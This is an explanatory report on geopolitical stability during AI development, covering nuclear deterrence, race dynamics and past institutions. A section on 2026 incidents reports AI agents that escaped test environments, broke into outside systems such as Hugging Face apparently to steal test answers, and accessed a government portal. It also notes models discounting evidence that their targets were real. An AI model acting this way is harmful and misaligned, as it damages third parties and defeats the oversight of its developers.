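# Who is responsible for geopolitical stability while advanced AI is developed?

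## What would it mean to be responsible for stability while advanced AI is built?

Geopolitical stability is a condition in which no major state expects to gain by war or coercion, and states can settle disputes before they escalate. It is compatible with rivalry, large armies, spying and trade disputes. It breaks down when a government concludes that it would do better to fight or threaten now than to wait.

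AI could affect geopolitical stability because a lead in it may compound. A state with better AI can use it to speed up research on AI and other technologies, and so may pull ahead faster than its rivals can respond. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a growing concern that such progress could upset balances of power and weaken deterrence, including nuclear deterrence. A government that expects to fall behind may cut corners to keep up, or may consider a preventive attack, made now because it expects to be weaker later.

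A body is responsible for geopolitical stability if governments have formally given it that task and the authority to carry it out. Several commentators say that no body has this responsibility during AI development, and this report uses "gap in responsibility" to mean the absence they describe. The phrase is also used in debates about who is to blame for what an autonomous weapon does, which is a separate problem.

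### Where AI stands in December 2026

Very few companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranks models on a common set of tests. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make essentially all of its top ten, according to *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), an AI entrepreneur's commentary on why American models have pulled ahead again. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon with 62 each. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is twelfth with 47.

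The size of the gap depends heavily on the measure. In late October Artificial Analysis added real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more private questions to its tests. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) recorded that before this revision the same Kimi model had 55 points, ahead of GPT-6 Astra, against 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) instead counted how many days open-weight models, which anyone can download, took to match a score that a closed model had reached earlier. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this measure, and Amazon's Ergo, an American model, was 177 days behind.

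So one official could honestly call the American lead eighteen points, another could call it three months, and in October a third could have called it nearly closed. 祁 thinks the newer tests are fairer because they reward long autonomous work over recall of facts. That seems right, but the scores still cover only models that companies have released, so no government can use them to work out what a rival's laboratory is running in private.

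### Strategic stability, the narrower idea

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from nuclear strategy, where "stability" has a narrower meaning. The economist Thomas Schelling, a leading deterrence theorist, recalls in the foreword to Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013) that strategists took the word from elementary physics, where an equilibrium is stable if it recovers after a disturbance. In 1957 a US government panel, the Gaither Committee, pointed out that a threat of retaliation deters only if the retaliating force can survive an attack, and that the American force was not assured of surviving one.

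Suppose each side's bombers and missiles are vulnerable on the ground. In a crisis, each side has a reason to fire first, because it may lose whatever it holds back. Each also knows that the other has the same reason, which makes waiting look even more dangerous. Schelling called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". He worried that it could turn a crisis, whatever its cause, into a war that neither side wanted, though he did not think it started wars by itself.

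Strategic stability usually means the absence of this pressure over two timescales. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, defines them as follows:

- **Crisis stability**: neither side has, or thinks it has, an incentive to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to do so.
- **Arms-race stability**: neither side has, or thinks it has, an incentive to enlarge or improve its nuclear force out of fear that the other would gain a meaningful advantage by striking first in a crisis.

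Acton regards them as one phenomenon because the same fear produces different actions depending on how much time a government has. In October 1969, during a border crisis with the Soviet Union, the Chinese defence minister Lin Biao put China's nuclear forces on alert within days because he expected an attack. Early in 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that Washington had examined a plan for a first strike. Acton argues that this news helped prompt both his decision to send missiles to Cuba and a longer build-up of Soviet long-range forces.

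The closest thing to an official definition of stability is in the *Soviet-United States Joint Statement* (1990), which set the aims for a further round of arms talks. The two governments committed to seeking agreements that would make nuclear forces more survivable, "remove incentives for a nuclear first strike" and establish a suitable relationship between offensive and defensive weapons. They also agreed to reduce the number of warheads on each missile or bomber, because by the 1980s each side had many more warheads than the other had missiles and bombers. This made a disarming first strike conceivable even though the two arsenals were equal in size.

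Many writers treat the statement as a definition of strategic stability, which simplifies it a little. PONARS Eurasia's *Smoke & Mirrors*, for example, reads it as defining the term, in essence, as a lack of incentives for a nuclear strike. Alexey Arbatov, who advised the Soviet delegation at the arms talks, told Anufriev (2024), in *Past treaties have fulfilled their purpose*, that the text was a convoluted compromise that offers a definition only indirectly. Viktor Koltunov, a retired general who also worked on those treaties, denies that it contains one. The idea's influence on policy is also disputed. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) questions the standard account that strategic stability was the foundation of US-Soviet arms control.

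Governments have since used the term much more broadly. In May 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", and Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, compares the two governments' published accounts. In Washington the phrase often implies lowering the risk of a clash between rival powers. The Chinese foreign minister's account also included keeping competition within "proper limits" and respecting China's "core interests", especially Taiwan; the White House summary did not mention Taiwan. Yu (2026), in *Between Beijing and Washington, how long can 'constructive strategic stability' last?*, likewise finds that Chinese usage extends far beyond nuclear weapons. China Policy's *Constructive strategic stability explained* summarises the argument of Shen Yi of Fudan University that the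 term also covers technology, trade and global governance.

That is close to geopolitical stability, so if the two governments gave some body the job of protecting "strategic stability", they could agree on the wording but have different jobs in mind. This report uses the term in its nuclear sense.

AI could affect stability in both senses. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, explain how it could erode nuclear stability. Widespread cheap sensors, AI to analyse their data and precise conventional missiles might together expose the mobile launchers and submarines that a state relies on for retaliation. They add that AI could also help leaders separate real signals from noise in a crisis. But the nuclear sense is too narrow to cover the ways AI could shift power between states without affecting nuclear weapons, such as through economic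 growth or cyber operations.

### Three tasks that people often confuse

Public discussion of "AI risk" tends to conflate three tasks: making AI models safe, regulating the military uses of AI, and keeping relations between states stable while AI advances. Aarne and Petrie treat them as separate problems. They point out that even an agreement that fully solved the first two, including the risk of humans losing control of AI, could leave the destabilising dynamic between states in place.

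If an American laboratory built a model that never deceived its operators and did exactly what they asked, that would be a major success for AI safety. But if the US government then asked the model to find Chinese submarines, the same reliability would alarm Beijing.

Suppose the United States and China prove to each other that none of their armed drones can fire without a human decision. This restriction would lower the risk of a battle starting by accident. It would not apply to a commercial data centre where AI systems are designing better AI systems, although a lead gained there might matter more than any number of drones. It also would not stop a civilian model from cheating on its safety tests.

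Stable relations between states would not solve the other problems either. Two governments might agree to share their best models so that neither falls behind, and the balance between them might hold for years. But if a shared model had a hidden flaw, both governments would have it, and either army could still field a targeting system that mistakes a bus for a tank.

The tasks do affect one another. A government that feels secure has less reason to rush an untested model into use, and a serious accident with a model could set off a crisis between states. Still, a long list of AI safety institutes and weapons talks would not by itself show that anyone looks after stability.

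### What a responsible body would have to do

The 1990 statement is a useful guide to the work because it deals with a similar problem for an older technology. Applied to AI, the work consists of five functions.

A body responsible for stability would have to assess who can do what. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other at the start of every year how they planned to change the size of their strategic forces. Missiles are easy to count, but AI capability is much harder to measure, as the scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro show. The body would also have to judge how much military or economic power a lead in test scores provides.

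Responsibility for stability includes reassuring rivals, and Aarne and Petrie distinguish two promises that a leading state could make to do so. Under a balance-of-power guarantee, it would promise to hold back or share what it builds so that it doesn't get too far ahead. Under a sovereignty guarantee, it could keep its lead but would promise not to use AI to threaten other states' independence, in particular by undermining their nuclear deterrents. They call the balance-of-power guarantee "a big ask", since the leader would be giving up a large advantage. Either promise needs verification, a way for other states to check that the leader is keeping its word, perhaps with chips that can prove what their owners have used them for.

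Being responsible for stability would include passing on warnings in a crisis. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union wanted measures to prevent a nuclear war from starting through accident, miscalculation, terrorism or "unexpected technological breakthrough". The equivalent for AI would include warnings about incidents in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm. Aarne and Petrie observe that if one state reported, without proof, that its model had gone rogue, others might suspect a trick to slow them down. Warnings would therefore have to come with evidence, and a telephone line alone might not be enough.

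States could agree to cap what goes into a model, such as the computation used to train it, or what the model can do. Inputs are easier to check, but researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation, so a fixed cap on computation would limit capabilities less each year. A cap on capabilities would be closer to what rivals fear, but to enforce it, inspectors would need tests that a determined cheater could not fool. Aarne and Petrie expect such tests to be technically quite difficult.

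**Responding to breaches.** Inspection deters cheating only if states expect consequences for being caught. The joint statement provides for data exchange, verification and reductions, but includes no response to a breach. Between two nuclear powers, the other side would presumably have resumed building weapons. That threat is weaker with AI, because a state that has already pulled ahead may be impossible to catch up with.

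Several organisations could share this work. Intelligence agencies might make assessments, diplomats might negotiate limits, and a technical secretariat might run inspections. Someone would still have to notice when no one was responsible for one of these functions.

### Five questions for judging any body

Many existing and proposed bodies deal with some part of this work. Five questions help show how much of it each could actually do.

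1. **Does it have a written mandate for this task?** A neighbouring mandate does not count. The US-China Board of Trade, a product of the May 2026 summit, has the right two members, but Liu notes that it appears to deal with "non-sensitive goods" and to leave AI, advanced chips and military technology outside the room.
2. **Are the decisive states members?** For frontier AI these are the United States and China. Anything that touches nuclear deterrence needs Russia too, all the more since New START, the treaty that bound US and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026, as Davenport (2026), in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, notes.
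3. **Can it get the information?** Most of what matters sits inside private companies or secret government programmes, whose owners have little wish to show it to a body that includes a rival.
4. **Can it act or compel?** Some bodies can only publish reports or call meetings. Others can inspect, impose penalties or withhold something that their members want.
5. **Can it act in time?** If Raschka's figure of about three months is even roughly right, a body that meets once a year could learn of a change in the lead long after it had happened.

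Few bodies could do well on all five questions, because doing better on one can make it harder to do well on another. A single government can often collect information and act on it within days, but its rivals are not represented in it and have little reason to believe its assurances. A body that includes those rivals can give more credible assurances, but each added member can withhold data or delay a decision.

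## How could AI development lead to war or a sudden shift of power?

AI development could lead to war or a sudden shift of power in at least four ways. A state that expects to fall behind might attack while it still can. AI might make nuclear forces easier to find or disable. Rivals might rush unsafe systems into use, and a government might mistake an AI accident for a deliberate attack. These dangers can make one another worse, but they rest on different assumptions, so a good reason to doubt one may not apply to the others.

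### Attack by a state that expects to fall behind

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers is that they may be unable to trust each other to keep it. A state that is growing stronger can promise to be generous later, but once it is stronger it will have an incentive to demand more, and no higher authority can enforce the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that a large, rapid shift of power can make war rational even when neither side is misinformed, because the rising state cannot concede enough now to make up for what the declining state will lose later.

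For example, suppose two states compete for a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow, and they can divide each prize between them. The declining state would win a war today with probability 0.6, and victory would give it both prizes. It would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself, so war today is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1 to it.

If the declining state keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole of today's prize, worth 1. Tomorrow it will be weaker, with only a chance *p* of winning a war, and the rising state will offer it no more than it could get by fighting, *p* − 0.1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + (*p* − 0.1), which is less than 1.1 whenever *p* is below 0.2.

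| Chance of winning tomorrow (*p*) | What it can expect tomorrow | What it needs today to keep the peace | Can the rising state pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | Only by conceding everything |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.1 | No |

The war in the bottom row is a waste for both sides. The rising state would win today with probability 0.4, so war is worth 0.8 to it, less its own costs. If the two states agreed that the declining state would get all of today's prize and 0.15 of tomorrow's, the declining state would have 1.15 and the rising state 0.85, and both would be better off than if they fought. But the declining state knows that the rising state could take the 0.15 back tomorrow.

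A credible guarantee about tomorrow would remove the reason to attack. Aarne and Petrie distinguish two kinds. A balance-of-power guarantee would stop *p* from falling below 0.2, so the declining state could still defend its share. A sovereignty guarantee would let *p* fall but reserve at least 0.1 of tomorrow's prize for the weaker state. The leader would give up less under a sovereignty guarantee, but the promise is harder to believe because a leader that broke it would face a rival too weak to respond. A sovereignty guarantee therefore needs enforcement that doesn't depend on the weaker state's strength.

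The result is sensitive to the losses from fighting and the value of tomorrow's prize. If the declining state's losses from fighting were 0.2 or more, war would be worth no more than 1, and the rising state could always prevent it by conceding today's prize. A war between nuclear powers would presumably cause far greater losses than that. But a lasting lead in AI would make tomorrow's prize more valuable. If that prize were worth 5, war would be worth 3.5, and the declining state would rather fight than let its chance of winning fall from 0.6 to 0.5. It would also accept much greater losses.

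Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply similar reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. For the sake of argument, they accept two beliefs held by supporters of an American race to build it: that it would give its first owner enough of an advantage to impose its will on other states, and that governments understand this. They argue that China would then rationally see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack before the project was finished. Rather than start an all-out war, it could use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, and hope that Washington would keep its response limited too. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a short version of the same argument, names data centres, chip factories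 and research facilities as likely targets. In terms of the example above, a limited attack is an attempt to bring the losses from fighting back down.

China could also try to steal the technology, which leaves the United States with a dilemma. If theft is possible, the American lead disappears. If security is good enough to prevent theft, China has more reason to attack, and the few heavily guarded sites that such security requires would make easier targets. Katzke and Futerman see three ways in which a state could race without a serious risk of war, and they reject all of them:

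- Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence means. But then they would not be racing, and there would be no need to beat them.
- It might hide the project. But rivals can watch energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
- Its rivals might think they could win. But that requires a very close race, with no time to spare for safety.

The argument is conditional, and there is little direct evidence for it. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly turned to military conflict. Players in a war game don't risk losing real cities, so the result is weak evidence of what the Chinese or US government would do.

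Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are more doubtful that a state would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a cyberattack might not stop a rival's programme, and the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either going to war over what looks like harmless computing, though some strategists want states to threaten sabotage openly as a deterrent. But Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Leaders' disbelief therefore offers little protection, since it would fade just as the lead began to matter. They add that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where the United States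 and China could already end up fighting for other reasons.

### Would a lead in AI be decisive?

The case for a preventive attack is strongest if whoever leads in AI will soon be able to dominate everyone else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects this. He wrote that states that have superintelligence would "wield complete dominance over those who don't" (quoted by Katzke and Futerman). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of democracies using AI to secure an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet collapse left the United States without a rival. People who expect so large a lead usually argue that better AI will speed up AI research, which will in turn produce better AI. Rendall and colleagues cite William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think that continued scaling could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade.

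Katzke and Futerman argue that AI could shift power suddenly only if military capability jumped very quickly and the leading state could prevent nuclear retaliation. If progress were gradual, other states would see what was coming and could catch up or interfere.

Sceptics doubt both conditions, for several reasons.

**Slow adoption.** A new weapon design does not shift the balance of power until an army has bought the weapon, built it in quantity and learned to use it. Rendall and colleagues credit this point to Fearon, among others. AI might greatly speed up weapon design, but production and training could still take years.

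Gradual improvements in AI tend to spread across borders, so a state can stay competitive without being first, and spying can help it catch up sooner. A lead of about three months, as in Raschka's count, would be decisive only if it grew or if three months were enough to turn better software into overwhelming force.

Fearon also argues that states could protect their nuclear forces in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. As long as some missiles were likely to survive an attack, the state leading in AI could not safely dictate terms.

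The sceptics are more convincing about present leads, since nobody has yet turned a few months' advantage in language models into the power to disarm a nuclear state. Their case is weaker if AI development enters a fast feedback loop, because a follower three months behind could then be much further behind in capability. Even then, the leader would need time to build things. Rendall and colleagues conclude that the effects on international relations are very hard to predict, which seems right.

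But a preventive attack depends on what governments expect, so it could happen even if the sceptics are correct. Mistaken confidence could cause a war as well. Fearon's 1995 article also explains how states can fight because they disagree about who would win, since each has private information and a motive to bluff. Rendall and colleagues think AI will make such disagreements more common, because its capabilities are hard to measure and because a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already broken into its networks.

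A sudden shift of power could also happen inside the leading state. Katzke and Futerman observe that an AI able to defeat foreign armies would give the few people who controlled it a similar advantage over their own country's courts, legislature and armed forces. Other states would then have to deal with a government whose promises depended on what a very small group wanted.

### AI that weakens nuclear deterrence

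A lead in AI can endanger nuclear forces even if it isn't decisive overall. AI could help an attacker find mobile launchers and submarines. Trinkunas and Lin also describe the danger of cyberattacks on command systems, which could cut nuclear forces off from their leaders or corrupt the information that passes between them, so that an order to fire might never arrive even if the missiles were intact.

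Both methods would let an attacker strike nuclear forces without using nuclear weapons. Strategists used to assume that this was generally impossible, and the assumption helped keep the peace, because anyone planning such an attack had to expect a nuclear reply. Now an attacker might gamble that its victim would hesitate to answer conventional missiles or malicious code with a nuclear strike.

The threatened state can see this too, and its precautions may be the greater danger. According to Trinkunas and Lin, a state that fears for its forces might plan to launch as soon as it is warned of an attack, lower its threshold for using nuclear weapons, or give field commanders advance permission to fire. Each step makes retaliation more certain but also makes accidental war more likely. Rendall and colleagues worry that a weaker state might go further and automate the decision to launch, as the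 Soviet Union did in part with its "dead hand" system.

False alarms are a problem for forces in this condition. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a bear tripped the perimeter alarm at a base near Duluth, Minnesota. The alert spread to Volk airfield in Wisconsin, where the wrong alarm sounded, announcing that war had begun. An officer realised the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptors took off. Trinkunas and Lin recount this case to show how much depended on someone doubting the machine. An AI adviser would have very few real nuclear crises to learn from and might be unable to explain its conclusions. Its users might trust it too much, and it could leave them less time to think.

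Many satellites and communications networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces, which creates a further risk of confusion. If an army disabled one to win a conventional battle, its opponent might conclude that a nuclear strike was about to follow.

Fearon's point about countermeasures applies most strongly here. A state needs only a few of its weapons to survive, and it can build more launchers, move them more often, use decoys or feed false data to the other side's sensors. Trinkunas and Lin also note that good cybersecurity can keep command networks working in a crisis. Cyberweapons, hypersonic missiles and satellite intelligence have been used in the war in Ukraine without leading to nuclear escalation, but none was used to try to disarm Russia, so the war is weak evidence of how a government would behave if it thought its deterrent was about to fail. Rendall and colleagues point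 out that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire.

### A race in which each side cuts safety

Safety testing takes time, so a developer that skips some of it can use a new system sooner. If two rivals each fear the other's success more than they fear an accident, both have a reason to test less.

Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is close to building superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it, with human survival at stake. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad. A government that cares only about its own survival will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. This calculation assumes the 20% is fixed, but American restraint might reduce it.

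They argue that it would. In their model, the two states face a trust dilemma, a game in which each wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. The model gives each state a score of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does.

With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. But this threshold depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back, and if it were more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Much of the dispute between supporters and opponents of a race is about the size of this payoff. Katzke and Futerman set it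 low because they think a lone racer would still risk an attack, a loss of control and the end of its own democracy.

They also argue that the assumption of a decisive advantage makes a loss of control more likely. To overpower every rival, including those with advanced AI, a system would have to improve extremely fast, and methods that controlled last month's version might fail on this month's. A race would also draw people and computing power away from research on control. Rendall and colleagues add that it would encourage secrecy, which makes joint safety research harder. If several groups could build superintelligence, the least cautious might determine what happened to everyone.

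Aschenbrenner concludes instead that the United States should race, because a comfortable lead would allow it to slow down at the critical moment and work on safety. This would work if the lead were large and rivals did nothing about it. But on Katzke and Futerman's account, a lead large enough to allow this would provoke an attack.

It is unclear how much governments are racing. Rendall and colleagues find that China, at least in public, is not obviously trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd in an all-out race, and neither country has imposed the secrecy of the early nuclear programmes. Rendall and colleagues also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks that people associated with the United States have constructed almost all of the story of a Chinese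 race to superintelligence. Still, the fear of a race can affect policy by itself. The Trump administration has cited the danger of losing ground to competitors as a reason to oppose regulation, and China may start to race if it becomes convinced that the United States already is.

### An AI incident mistaken for a deliberate attack

AI could trigger a conflict even if nobody has superintelligence or a decisive advantage. An AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, might break into a foreign network that nobody told it to enter. The victim would see the intrusion but have to guess who was behind it and why. If relations were already tense, the victim might assume the worst and retaliate. AI agents made such intrusions several times in 2026, and those cases show how hard it can be to guess correctly.

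In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, stated that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack. The company had technical expertise and records of more than 17,000 events, but days after the attack it still did not know which model the agent had used. It reported the attack to the police. OpenAI publicly identified its models as the source on 21 July.

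OpenAI had not known either. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company discovered its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. The scale of the attack became clear later. In late August, the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that METR, an independent AI research institute, had counted about 700 agents, where earlier accounts had assumed one or two. A government facing 700 coordinated intruders could easily have mistaken them for a military operation. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Schneier (2026) asked readers to imagine that the model had been Chinese: "This would be an international crisis."

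The victim of an AI cyberattack may not notice it. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs and disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had been able to contact had detected the intrusion. In one case, the model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. One of them belonged to a security company that the model had no information about, so a victim's identity can be a poor guide to the attacker's aim.

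In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It also revised its July explanation, which had described the incidents as closer to operational failures in which the models reasonably believed their targets were simulated. After closer study, it concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the targets were real and had acted recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic revised its account of the models' motives within weeks even though it had complete records, and a foreign government with only its own server logs would find it much harder to determine why a model acted as it did.

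An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into non-public files on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics on 18 June, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026) reported that OpenAI discovered this in August and told Australian officials on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach. The agent had also written files to an internal server, but OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken "way too long". Because OpenAI did not discover the breach until August, it could have sincerely but wrongly denied responsibility if Australia had asked in July.

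None of these intrusions caused a crisis between states. The victims were private organisations and the government of an American ally, the known damage was limited, and the developers eventually acknowledged what had happened. A crisis would be much harder to avoid if an American AI agent entered a Chinese military network, because Beijing would have good reason to disbelieve an American denial. The incident channel that the two countries agreed in September to set up could carry a warning, but only after someone had discovered the intrusion.

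AI can also cause mistakes by the side that interprets the evidence. Earlier in 2026, American forces in the Middle East prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because an intelligence report written with the help of AI said it was carrying nuclear weapons components. An analyst had misidentified the cargo. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays the story from CNN, which relied on four anonymous sources, so the details are uncertain. *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026) reports that officials found the error shortly before the operation was due to begin.

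## Who looked after stability between great powers in the past?

Governments have never put one body in charge of stability between the great powers and given it the means to do the job. In the nineteenth century the powers consulted one another at conferences. After 1945 the UN Security Council had formal responsibility for peace, but the United States and the Soviet Union could each veto any action against themselves. After a more ambitious plan failed, they managed their nuclear rivalry mostly through small bodies with narrow tasks.

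### The Concert of Europe

Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia agreed in November 1815, after Napoleon's defeat, to hold regular meetings about their common interests. France joined them in 1818. The arrangement, which historians call the Concert of Europe, had no staff, headquarters or budget. Foreign ministers and ambassadors ran it, and their main rule was that no power should change borders in Europe without consulting the others.

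This was enough to settle some dangerous disputes. When the Belgians revolted against their Dutch king in 1830, the other powers feared that France would annex the country. Their representatives met in London, recognised Belgium as independent and in 1839 guaranteed its neutrality. As late as 1912 and 1913, another London conference helped keep Austria-Hungary and Russia out of the Balkan Wars.

But the powers soon disagreed about what the Concert was for. Austria, Prussia and Russia wanted to suppress revolutions in other countries, and Britain refused to help. Britain and France fought Russia in the Crimea from 1854, and the wars that united Italy and Germany changed borders with little consultation among the powers. By 1914 the powers had formed two rival alliances. On 26 July that year, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, proposed a conference of ambassadors. Germany refused the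 next day, and Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia the day after. Nobody had the authority to call a meeting that Germany didn't want, and there was no time to persuade it.

### A world authority for atomic energy

The first American plan for controlling nuclear weapons went much further than consultation. Early in 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, asked a group of advisers under David Lilienthal how countries could use atomic energy without an arms race. The group included Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb.

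The same uranium and many of the same plants could serve either a power station or a bomb. If states owned the plants, inspectors would have to work out what each state intended to do with them. The Acheson-Lilienthal report therefore proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own the world's fissile material, the uranium and plutonium from which bombs can be made. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, the plan relied less on inspection than on the authority running the dangerous activities itself. A state with a secret uranium mine would be breaking the rules whatever it said the uranium was for. The report also proposed spreading the plants among several countries, so that if one state seized those on its territory, the others would have a warning and plants of their own.

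The financier Bernard Baruch, chosen by President Harry Truman, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. The report had deliberately avoided the question of enforcement. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Baruch added specific penalties for violations such as illegally owning a bomb, and wanted them decided by majority vote, with no veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working.

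Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb first and organising control afterwards. The order mattered because Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to stop work on a bomb while the United States still had some, and then trust Washington to disarm. This was the commitment problem Fearon described, with Moscow as the weaker side. Majority voting offered Moscow little protection, because most UN members at the time leaned towards Washington.

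A fairer plan would probably not have succeeded. Soviet documents published in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November 1946 Joseph Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but within the Security Council, where he had a veto. A few weeks earlier, a scientific adviser had complained that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject all verification, so the concession may have been mostly for show. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up.

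The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed Baruch's proposals at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked them. A former adviser to the French delegation recalled in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that the Soviet Union made a proposal in 1947 very similar to the non-proliferation treaty that the superpowers accepted two decades later, by which time it had its own nuclear arsenal.

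### Inspection instead of ownership

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, leaves nuclear plants under national control and inspects them. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had considered and rejected this method, according to a history by the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American nuclear weapons plant.

The agency's inspections, known as safeguards, work much like a financial audit. A state declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and reports each movement. Inspectors then compare the records with their own measurements. Suppose a store starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships out 30 kg. It should have 90 kg left. If the inspectors find only 80 kg, the missing 10 kg is a serious problem, because the agency treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb. Between visits, seals and cameras help show whether anyone has moved the material.

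Accounts alone are less reliable at large plants. If a plant handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and could measure it only to within 1%, inspectors might mistake the removal of 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, for measurement error.

An audit also can't find material that a state never declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had pursued a secret weapons programme while the agency was checking its declared sites. In 1997 the agency's board approved an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more information, wider access and the right to test for traces of nuclear material, but it applies only in states that accept it. If a state breaks its obligations, the board can report it to the Security Council, but the agency can't impose sanctions itself.

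Most states accept safeguards because of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970. The treaty places different obligations on two groups:

- **States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967** (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states to make them.
- **All other members** promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material.

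All members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and all promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. But the treaty sets no deadline for disarmament and doesn't require the five nuclear powers it recognises to open their arsenals to inspection. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Any member can leave with three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

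The NPT limits the number of states with nuclear weapons, but it does little to prevent a war between two states that already have them. Washington and Moscow created other arrangements to prevent such a war.

### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between President John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev sometimes took many hours to arrive. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes how quickly the two governments acted once they saw the danger. The United States proposed a direct link in December 1962, and it was working by 30 August 1963.

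The first hotline was a teletype system, with military operators in the Pentagon and civilians in Moscow. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, the American and Soviet governments rejected a telephone because leaders would have depended on rapid translation. Written messages gave leaders time to read carefully and think before replying. The line was for heads of government in an emergency, and the operators had no authority to negotiate.

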